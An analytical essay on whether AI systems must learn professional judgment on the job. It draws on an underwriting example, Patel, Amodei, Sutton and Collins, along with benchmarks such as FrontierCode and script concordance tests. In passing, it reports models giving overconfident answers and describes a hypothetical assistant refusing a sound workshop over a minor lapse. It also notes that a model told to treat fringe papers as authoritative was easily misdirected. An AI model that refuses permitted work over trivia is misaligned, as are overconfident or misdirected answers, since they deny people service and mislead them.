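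Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs derived from human work, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the checker could always determine whether a proof was valid. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They expect new systems to do so because the world offers many things to measure, such as costs, error rates and exam results. A user would state a goal, a learned function would combine the relevant measurements into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would be used to correct that function over time.

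In underwriting, as AIG's payment figures show, many of these measurements come years late. Silver and Sutton count such delays as a safety benefit because they limit how fast AI could improve itself, but they also limit how fast an underwriting assistant could learn from liability claims. Silver and Sutton also concede that systems that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

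### A world too big to store

The most general version of the position is the big world hypothesis. In a talk summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, Javed said that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent (the system that learns and acts), so the agent cannot represent the best way to behave. A bigger computer does not necessarily help, because the world includes other people's computers, which also grow more powerful. In a 2024 paper summarised in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton argued that the world grows more complex as computing power grows.

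An agent that cannot store everything has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. Suppose an assistant can store only one figure for the cost of rebuilding a square metre of workshop. It spends a year in a region where the cost is $1,000, then a year in one where it is $2,000. A fixed compromise of $1,500 would be wrong by $500 on every application. If the assistant instead updated its figure from recent invoices, the figure would be wrong only for a while after the move. Updating helps here even though neither region's costs have changed. A larger assistant could store both figures, but if Javed and Sutton are right, there will always be more such differences than it can store.

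Whether the argument works depends on a race between memory and complexity. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical study of learners with limited memory, makes this exact. Let N measure the complexity of the world, M the number of memory states available to the learner, and L* the smallest loss it can achieve compared with an ideal reasoner. If M grows faster than N, so that M/N rises without limit, then

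L* → 0 as N → ∞

and the learner ends up doing nearly as well as the ideal. If M grows no faster than N, learning eventually becomes harder even though the learner has more memory than before. This second result needs an assumption, roughly that no tiny fraction of the possible situations accounts for much of the probability. Everyday underwriting probably breaks that assumption, because a few kinds of small shop make up much of the work. The cases that call for judgment are the unusual ones, where it is more plausible.

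Other work on the hypothesis mostly assumes it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes test environments in which extra capacity always helps and the best agent of limited size never stops learning. Requiring these properties for a good test does not establish that an insurance office has them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues from the fact that the agent is part of the environment it is trying to predict, a reason that would apply to an agent of any size. An insurer's assistant is in that position whenever its prices affect which restaurants apply.

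The rival Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data are converging on one shared model of reality. If so, an agent trained in enough varied simulations might not need to learn anything more in the real world. The evidence does not yet show which hypothesis is closer to the truth, and the answer could differ between physics, which is the same everywhere, and the habits of a particular broker.

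### Where its holders stood in 2026

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around learning from experience. Its first funding round reportedly raised one billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post from March. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they called synthetic data, the artificial examples on which many developers now train models, "a big mistake", arguing that no simulator can match the world's complexity. Sutton said language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he objected to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. All three still hold that AI should learn from experience, though each now also has a company that depends on the idea.

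Patel has changed his forecast. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In November 2026 he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's rapid progress in mathematics had persuaded him that AI would soon automate AI research, which would then supply whatever abilities were missing. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had made much the same argument in reply to his original essay.

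He still holds the same view of what AI lacks. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone comparison and argued that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people while it had to pass notes from session to session. Eleven days after his new forecast, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said of OpenAI's GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." Those problems are among the most famous in mathematics, so it is hard to blame the failure on a general lack of intelligence.

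Others who accept that learning at work matters disagree about how hard it will be to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That August, Patel still described it as a future development.

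### The argument premise by premise

These writers start from different places, but their reasoning about work comes to roughly this:

1. Professional judgment depends on particulars that belong to one workplace and keep changing.
2. The data that developers train on before release do not contain those particulars.
3. Nobody can write the particulars down completely.
4. Therefore a system has to learn them in place, by doing the work.

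The furniture workshop example supports the first premise, but only for part of the decision. When the senior underwriter struck out the sprinkler clause, she relied on the general fact that an approved cabinet makes a varnish fire less likely, and on the local fact that this insurer treats its guideline on flammable liquids as optional. The local fact might stop being true after a bad year of fires. Some of the hardest judgments depend entirely on local knowledge, such as whether a certain broker's descriptions of a building are reliable.

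The second premise holds for information that is private or does not exist yet. The models that Dsouza and colleagues tested had not learned from general training which products their fictional insurer sold. But an insurer could give a developer ten years of its files. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, argued on Patel's podcast that data on white-collar tasks are so easy to collect that most such tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped. A model could learn from old files how this insurer has treated cabinets, but not about entirely new hazards, as e-bike batteries in restaurants once were.

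The third premise is the weakest. Playing the saxophone is a bodily skill, whereas an underwriter works mostly with documents and conversation. Patel himself expected summaries to fail mainly outside software engineering, which he described as very text-based, and underwriting is closer to programming than to music in this respect. His example from Claude Code is also weaker evidence than it seems. The summary was poor because it omitted the reason for the improvement, but somebody could have written that reason down, so the example doesn't show that some knowledge can't be recorded in notes.

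Some of the senior underwriter's knowledge is probably tacit in Polanyi's sense. But the assistant might still learn from her past decisions without anyone stating the rule behind them, as Patel's model picked up his style from paragraphs he had rewritten. The insurer could keep her past cases and show the assistant the relevant ones with each new case.

Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that keeping past cases in a model's context does not scale. Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. In training, the same model retained about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. Patel thinks that compression on this scale is part of learning, because it forces a learner to keep the general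 lesson and drop the transcript. He also notes that newer designs need less working memory, and a search that finds the twenty most relevant cases would avoid loading the rest. The third premise therefore becomes an engineering claim that stored cases will not be enough, because the search will miss some relevant ones or the model will fail to generalise from those it finds.

The first two premises are enough to show that something in the system has to change after deployment, if only its notes. Patel's stronger conclusion, that the system's weights must change, also needs the third premise. Neither conclusion implies that a system placed in an office would learn the right things there, since the doctor who spread typhoid was also learning on the job.

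### Pooling what many copies learn

In June 2025 Patel extended the idea of shared updates, pointing out that copies of a model working in different jobs could merge what they learn. One system would then in effect be learning every job at once, which he thought might produce superintelligence without further advances in algorithms.

Pooling experience across copies of an AI assistant would help with rare events. Suppose oily rags start a fire in one workshop in 5,000 each year. An office that insures 200 workshops can expect such a fire about once in 25 years, and an underwriter there could retire without encountering one. Copies of an assistant in 500 such offices would together encounter about 20 a year. Pooling would also supply enough similar cases to show whether waiving the sprinkler clause was wise.

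Patel expects the gains to diminish. In a passage a reader quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he suggested that the first thousand copies doing consultancy work would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see much the others had missed. The reader replied that other jobs may have a longer tail of unusual cases. Underwriting looks like one of them, at least for commercial property.

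The difficulty is that pooling favours whatever workplaces have in common. Let pᵢ be the share of cabinet cases in which insurer i waives the clause, and nᵢ the number of such cases it contributes. If the pooled data do not identify the insurer, a model trained to predict the underwriter's decision will learn the average:

p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose one insurer contributes 1,000 cases and always waives the clause, while others contribute 9,000 and never do. Then p is 0.1. An assistant that recommends the more likely decision will always recommend keeping the clause, so it will be wrong in every case from the first insurer. Its overall accuracy will still be 90%, so a developer who checked only that figure might not notice the problem.

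Labelling each case with the insurer's name would fix this example. It would work less well for an insurer with only twelve cabinet cases, or for a difference nobody thought to label, such as one broker's habit of exaggerating. Patel sees the same obstacle in practice. Because changing weights takes so much data, the products that had learned from live use by mid-2026 had each learned one thing across millions of users. The code editor Cursor, for example, learned which edits programmers accept. A shared training run tends to lose the differences between a job at one company and the same job at another.

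The alternative is to store local knowledge separately for each client, either in a memory, as Weber and Taneja propose, or in a set of weights. Separate weights are expensive for small users. AI hardware is efficient when it uses the same weights to answer thousands of requests at once, and Patel estimates that an individual with a private set might use more than 100 times as much computing per answer. A small brokerage, unlike a large insurer, does not generate enough traffic to avoid most of that extra computing.

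Employers may also not want AI models to train on their work. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow it, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. An insurer with unusually good underwriters would contribute the most to a pooled model and gain the least from it, while its competitors would benefit from its expertise.

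## The case that judgment can be trained before deployment

An insurer that refused to let anyone train on its files could still use a model with fixed weights, if the model already had good judgment and could read what it needed to know about the office. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this arrangement may be enough for most work. On this view, very broad training gives a model general skill, and the text in its context supplies the local facts, so its weights don't have to change for it to cope with each workplace's habits.

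### Broad training and a long context

Amodei made this argument in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of mostly literary text, generalised poorly to other kinds of writing, and that models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad collection of web pages. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression without having been trained to. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of task.

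This was also his answer to Patel's argument about the practice environments that AI companies buy. He said Anthropic wants the environments to be varied enough for the model to generalise to skills they don't cover, and does not use them to teach every skill one at a time.

He conceded that models learn much less efficiently than people, since they need to train on trillions of words. He suggested that training partly does what evolution did for people, because a model starts from random weights while a child starts with a brain that evolution has already organised. Once trained, a model learns quickly from the text in its context, and a million tokens of context can hold as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He said broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. Anthropic was also working on continual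 learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

If one insurance application with its reports and accounts runs to 20,000 tokens, a million-token context holds only fifty applications. It could easily hold the insurer's guidelines, but not all the cases from a senior underwriter's career. Amodei regards extending the context as an engineering problem of training models on longer texts and finding the memory to run them. Patel answered that context lengths had grown little in about two years, and that users report worse results when a model has to consider a very long text.

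Amodei's main example was programming. An engineer who joins a company may need six months to understand its code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel was wary of relying on what users say. In a 2025 study, experienced programmers working on projects they knew well felt that AI had made them more productive, although it had made them about 20% less productive. He also objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code records what their predecessors did and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei took this as support for his view that, where a record exists, reading it can replace months of learning on the job.

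How much judgment a model can learn before deployment depends a good deal on how much of the job is on record. An underwriting office keeps applications, guidelines and past decisions, so a model could read how the senior underwriter handled the last thirty applications from workshops. But the office probably has no note of the phone call in which a broker mentioned that the sprinklers had been off since spring. New employees spend their first few weeks collecting such missing material, and Amodei proposed that a model do much the same for Patel's video editing, by watching earlier interviews, reading audience posts, going through past edits and questioning the staff.

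Amodei's remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said that models already carry skills over from checkable tasks to these, and he was almost sure that progress would continue. But much of professional judgment is also hard to check. For example, nobody can tell within a month, or from one workshop, whether waiving the sprinkler clause was right.

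### Reasons instead of rules

A model with broad knowledge could still apply a guideline too literally, as the underwriting assistant did with the varnish. Anthropic tries to prevent this by teaching its Claude models the reasons for the behavior it wants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had been training Claude to follow a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. In January, it announced that it was replacing the list with a document that explains the company's reasons.

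That document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), states that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation so thoroughly that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to find the best action where such rules would fail. The senior underwriter understands the guideline on flammable liquids this way. She knows that it exists to limit fires, so she could have written it herself and can see when a cabinet makes it pointless. Anthropic also keeps a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons. They resemble an insurer's basic guidelines, which no underwriter may waive.

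*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. Synthetic data might pair an awkward request that a model invented with a response that fits the constitution. To rank responses, a developer compares several answers to the same request, then trains the model to make the better ones more likely. The constitution's reasons therefore shape the weights before release, and Claude does not have to work them out from customers' corrections.

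Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had arrived at this approach by trying it. He said that a model taught a list of prohibitions, such as not explaining how to hot-wire a car, did not really understand them and generalised poorly from them, while one taught principles behaved more consistently and handled unusual cases better. He gave no figures. The principles also concern a model's general conduct, so it is an extrapolation to expect a model trained on them to apply the same understanding to an insurer's guidelines.

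Anthropic compares its approach to trusting experienced senior professionals to use judgment rather than follow a rigid checklist. Those professionals became trustworthy through years of handling cases and being corrected, which Claude has not had in any one workplace. The comparison works only if training can replace that experience.

### Skill learned from records

Some of the best field evidence that AI can be trained in judgment before deployment comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on records of past conversations. The assistant made suggestions during chats, which the agents could ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the study could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, a language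 model from 2020, and the data covered more than three million chats, according to a summary of the study, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026).

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled gained about 30%, and the quality of their work improved too. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

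In the 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that this pattern arose because the model spread the best practices of the abler workers. A good support agent knows when to ask one more question and when a customer has misdescribed the fault. The agent probably could not write all of this down, but the skill shows in thousands of transcripts. Like Polanyi's apprentice, the model seems to have learned some unstated rules from examples, although it had only text and had never handled a customer. The uneven gains fit this explanation, since agents who already worked this way had little to learn. Agents also kept some of their improvement during outages, so the assistant had taught them something as well as saving them typing.

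The study supports a narrower claim than Amodei's. People decided whether to use each suggestion, so the study does not show how well the model would have judged alone. Support agents also find out quickly whether they have solved a problem, and their records include the result, whereas an insurer's files on liability cover may not contain the outcome for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which individual agents had seldom met but which still appeared often enough in the data for the model to learn from. Very rare problems, which include many of the cases that most need judgment, have few examples even in the training data. The model also depended on skilled people having done the work first, so a company that stopped employing them would soon have no records of how to handle its new products.

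A later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had more mixed results. An AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it did not reduce the number of customers who got in touch again within three days. It also disrupted the best agents' routines. An employer who looked only at ratings would have missed that the assistant did not improve the solutions customers received.

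### Agreement with expert panels

Medical educators have a test designed for judgment under uncertainty, the script concordance test. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give guidelines for writing one. The examinee reads a short case and considers a possible diagnosis or treatment. A new fact then arrives, and the examinee says how much more or less likely it makes that option. Experienced doctors answer the same questions, and the examinee's score depends on agreement with them. In the usual method of scoring, if nₖ members of the panel chose answer k, and n* chose the most popular answer, then

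credit for answer k = nₖ / n*

Suppose fifteen doctors consider whether a normal blood test makes a clot less likely. Nine say "less likely", four say "no change" and two say "much less likely". An examinee then earns 1 point for answering "less likely", 0.44 for "no change" and 0.22 for "much less likely". The less common answers earn partial credit because experts can reasonably disagree.

Scores on these tests rise with training. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), medical students averaged 51.6, doctors training in the specialty 71.2, and specialists 76.7. The test therefore seems to measure something people gain from supervised work, and a frozen model that scored like a specialist would be strong evidence for Amodei's position.

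In 2025 the models did not score that well. McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 questions from ten sets, which 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) had also answered. In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o came first of four models with 63.6%. The published version covered ten models. *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The models equalled or beat the students on several tests but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

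The models chose extreme answers too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. An underwriting assistant with this fault might refuse to insure a sound workshop because its last sprinkler inspection was a week late. Models trained to reason step by step were especially prone to strong, definite answers. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reported that some tuning meant to make models more helpful had worsened their overconfidence, so training before deployment can evidently teach bad judgment as well as good.

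All of these models are more than a year old, and later ones may do much better. The test also cannot measure judgment better than the panel's, because it scores models on agreement with the panel. A model that identified something the panel had missed would lose marks, which is Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement.

Agreement can also hide a loss of variety. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to essay questions on Thai law. They agreed where the marking rules prescribed how to grade. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. The models had filled the gap in a way that most of the experts would defend. But a firm that chose a model for its agreement with staff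 would tend to get the majority reading, even where the minority reading may be just as reasonable.

### Changes that a maintainer would accept

Programming allows a more practical test. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. A change can pass all the automated tests and still be wrong for the project because it ignores the project's conventions or will cause trouble later. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that AI agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025.

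Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, built FrontierCode, a benchmark based on the maintainer's decision (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives one project's code and one reported problem for each task, and works alone. Hidden tests and a marking scheme written by a maintainer then determine the score. The scheme covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

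In October 2026 the company released a harder version. The reference solutions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Some criteria are blocking, which means that a change that fails one of them scores nothing. If aᵢ is the share of the marks for criterion i, and rᵢ is how well the change meets it, the score is in outline

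a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … if the change meets every blocking criterion, and 0 otherwise

A model could score 45% on the benchmark by earning 90% of the marks on half the tasks and failing a blocking criterion on the rest, so a score of 45% does not show that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
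| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the highest of the six models it compared. These models scored within eight points of each other on the older test but were more than twenty points apart on the new, harder one. None of them had worked on the projects under a maintainer's supervision, so the differences must come largely from what their developers did before release, which helps the case for training beforehand.

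Even the best model misses about half of the marks. Cognition says that models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. Senior colleagues teach junior ones similar things. METR warns against reading its own result as a fundamental limit, because the agents couldn't revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human programmer would.

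Frozen models reach broadly similar levels in some other professions. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports June results for tasks modelled on professional jobs. On their first attempt, the best models in its comparison succeeded on 40.9% of a corporate lawyer's tasks, 57.0% of an investment banking analyst's and 55.5% of a management consultant's.

### Context that somebody else has gathered

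Critics can object that these tests supply what a newcomer would have to discover. Whoever wrote a script concordance question has already picked out the relevant symptoms and the one new fact worth considering. A FrontierCode task comes with the problem identified and the right project provided. In an office, nobody tells the junior underwriter to ask how varnish is stored. A model could score well by reasoning soundly about details someone else had picked out, without showing that it can notice them itself, which is a large part of judgment.

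Research at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gives the objection some support. In April 2026 the group's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* described tests of 21 language models. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive information about a patient. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor needs that list early, when there is little information, to decide what to find out next.

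Defenders of frozen models can reply that a model doesn't need new weights to look for information. It can open files, search old decisions and ask questions, as Amodei suggested for the video editor. Researchers have also tested a model on unedited records from real emergency cases, starting at triage, when a record contains very little. They concluded that it was good enough to justify clinical testing (Scientific Frontline, *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*, 2026). The model was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024 (Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). However, it still relied on someone having examined each patient and decided what to write down.

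Tests on private code provide another partial answer, because a model cannot have read that code in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested AI agents on ten tasks in code licensed from businesses, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Each business has its own rules and ways of writing code, which the agents had to learn by reading. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a frozen model can discover some local conventions for itself, although it still fails more often than not.

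Asking questions can fill gaps in the record, but the assistant will have to ask again next time unless the software saves the answer as a note. Saving it counts as deployment-time learning, so Amodei and Patel would disagree mainly about whether such notes can record enough of what the senior underwriter knows. Single-task tests can't settle that, because each task ends before the model would need the note again.

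## The case that a machine cannot take part in a practice

Amodei and Patel disagree about how an AI system could acquire judgment, but both assume that it could. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt this. Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill depends on having a body and caring about things. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that some knowledge belongs to communities, and that newcomers acquire it only by living and talking among their members. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith holds that judgment needs a commitment to the world that computers lack. Critics of AI often use such arguments to support two different claims at once: that a machine cannot decide well in a particular case, and that it cannot answer for what it decides.

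### A body and something at stake

In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers tried to give programs common sense by storing facts. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, thought that a few million facts would be enough. Hubert Dreyfus's *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) argues that the real difficulty was knowing which facts matter in a given situation. Minsky had suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts normally relevant to each. But a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would take another stored description, and so on without end.

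Dreyfus illustrates the problem with a bet on a horse race. A gambler usually considers the horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. Someone who knows racing can recognize that such a fact matters when they hear it, although nobody could list all such facts in advance. Similarly, an underwriter who hears that the furniture workshop has started evening classes can see that this matters, because beginners will now be handling the varnish.

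Dreyfus thought people escape the problem because experience changes how a situation looks to them. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher notices the windows and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. He drew on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who reported that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its brain's patterns for all other smells changed too. Freeman contrasted this with computer memory, where adding an item leaves the others unchanged. A language model's weights are more like the rabbit's brain in this respect than saved notes are, since training on one example can change the model's response to many others, while adding a note leaves the other notes as they were. Dreyfus's account of learning therefore gives some support to Patel's view that experience has to reach the weights.

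However, new weights would not have satisfied Dreyfus. What stands out to people depends on their needs, their size, how they move and the culture they grew up in. He concluded that a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with desires, pleasures and pains, and he saw no chance of anyone building one. If he was right, machines without such a body should miss facts whose importance is obvious to people.

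*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) reports a small test from April 2025 based on the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, a contestant hoping to win a car chooses one of three boxes. One box holds the car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car and the contestant should therefore keep the original box. All 20 language models they asked recommended swapping. Fourteen people also answered, and the ten whose answers Collins and Thorne kept all considered that survivors might prefer the goat.

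The comparison was not quite even, because Collins and Thorne had first explained the original problem and its solution to the people, which probably made the apocalypse stand out as the point of the question. The comparison also used only one puzzle, and the models are now well over a year old.

Two of Dreyfus's own predictions have proved wrong. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus predicted no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Grandmasters seemed to take in the whole board at once, while a computer could only search through possible moves, whose number soon becomes unmanageable. But computers only needed to search a little further ahead than people can. According to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus also claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can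 turn into instructions. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, even though they have nothing like human needs or desires.

Dreyfus may have described human skill correctly in both cases, but the machines reached the same result in a different way. Language models can also get around his argument because they learn from text written by people with bodies and needs, and that text already records much of what matters to people. For example, an assistant can learn from it that underwriters worry about varnish as a fire risk, without fearing fire itself.

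### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Collins had made a similar point about people in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004). He accepts that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but argues that an individual can learn the language without such a body. He calls fluency in the language of a practice, without the ability to do the work, interactional expertise. He has this expertise himself, having spent 45 years among physicists who detect gravitational waves. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) mentions that he has twice passed as a physicist in imitation games, where judges question a real member of a group and a pretender.

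This should encourage anyone building an AI apprentice, because a language model has no body but a great deal of language. Collins thinks that it lacks something else. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds:

| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why it stays unspoken | Everyday example | In an underwriting office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has made the effort to describe it, though someone could | A cook's unwritten changes to a recipe | Why the senior underwriter struck out a clause |
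| Somatic | The body can do it, but the person cannot say how | Balancing on a bicycle | Noticing a faint smell of solvent on a site visit |
| Collective | It belongs to a society and changes with it | Cycling in traffic | What brokers currently mean by "good housekeeping" |

Relational knowledge is no barrier in principle. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which the laser needed, but they could succeed without knowing that, and the reason became widely understood only later. The reason missing from Patel's Claude Code summary was also relational knowledge.

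Lowney notes that Collins also accepts that people could, in principle, make somatic knowledge explicit. His case against machines therefore rests on collective knowledge. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One of them called it "professionally done", but they decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the paper as a familiar kind of attack on relativity. Collins argues that physicists learn to make such choices mainly by talking to one another in small groups, where language models are not present. This is probably also how underwriters learn whose inspection reports to discount.

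A model should therefore do well where experts have settled a question in writing, and badly where the knowledge still circulates in conversation. Collins and colleagues asked a group of models to write up a supposed discovery by the gravitational-wave detector LIGO of a black hole with the mass of 1,000 suns orbiting a neutron star with the mass of ten suns. Only one or two models pointed out that no neutron star can be that heavy, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair. However, the researchers had not asked the models to check the finding.

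In a second demonstration, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten fringe papers on each of two topics and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists gave most of its answers 2 out of 10 or less, while the ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10. But the instructions forbade comparison with mainstream physics, so the low scores show how easily someone can misdirect a model. The ordinary model had evidently learned the consensus from written text.

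Collins and Thorne explain the goat puzzle in the same way. They think models seem to get cleverer because people write more solutions down, and they expected models to solve this one within a year or two of publication. That makes the theory hard to refute, because they can put a model's failure down to a lack of understanding and its later success down to having read the answer. But their own paper reports a success that is awkward for the theory, and they call it a puzzle. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the standard Monty Hall answer even when the doors were made of glass. Later it got that version right, and also one Collins had made up, in which the doors were opaque but the goats had left droppings on their way in.

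They also claim that models fail whenever someone asks a new kind of question, except in "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress needs only time and resources. The Millennium Prize problems that Patel said GPT-6 could solve are hard to fit into this account. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but they had lacked the ideas needed to solve these problems.

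Others dispute the theory of knowledge behind the argument. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, the philosopher Stephen Turner argues that learning from other people can explain what Collins explains by knowledge that belongs to the group as a whole. If so, a machine needs enough of the right interactions. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes another reply, Budding's argument that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a common internal cause produces its behaviour in all the cases the rule covers. An assistant would tacitly know that safe storage reduces the need for sprinklers if one internal mechanism led it to waive the clause for cabinets, detached sheds and underground tanks.

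Despite his reputation as a critic, Collins leaves open the possibility that a machine could take part in a practice. He and Thorne can imagine placing a language model among physicists to learn from their conversation, as he did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, because people learn from talk in a structured order, first in the family, then at school and then in a profession. They also warn that nobody could control what a model learned from a constant flow of speech, whereas scientists decide whom to admit to their discussions. Collins's position is thus close to the view that AI must learn on the job, with strict conditions on whom it learns from.

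### Taking part in a conversation

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the psychologist Marek McGann think that access to more talk would not be enough. Their paper *Large Models of What?* (2024) starts from enactivism, a theory on which living beings make sense of the world by acting in it to keep themselves going. On this view, language is something people do together, and a record of their words leaves out much of it. A transcript of a broker's phone call, for instance, might omit the pause before the answer about past claims. They argue that language models lack three things human speakers have: a body, participation in a shared activity, and precarity, which means having something to lose.

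Some of their predictions are about behaviour. In ordinary conversation, people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds, according to research they cite, whereas language models seldom asked. They also predicted that models would not invent words to keep a conversation going. People on social media write "unalive" for "dead" to get past automatic filters, because they badly want to discuss the subject and share enough experience to understand the new word. A model might swap words if prompted, but it would feel no pressure to do so.

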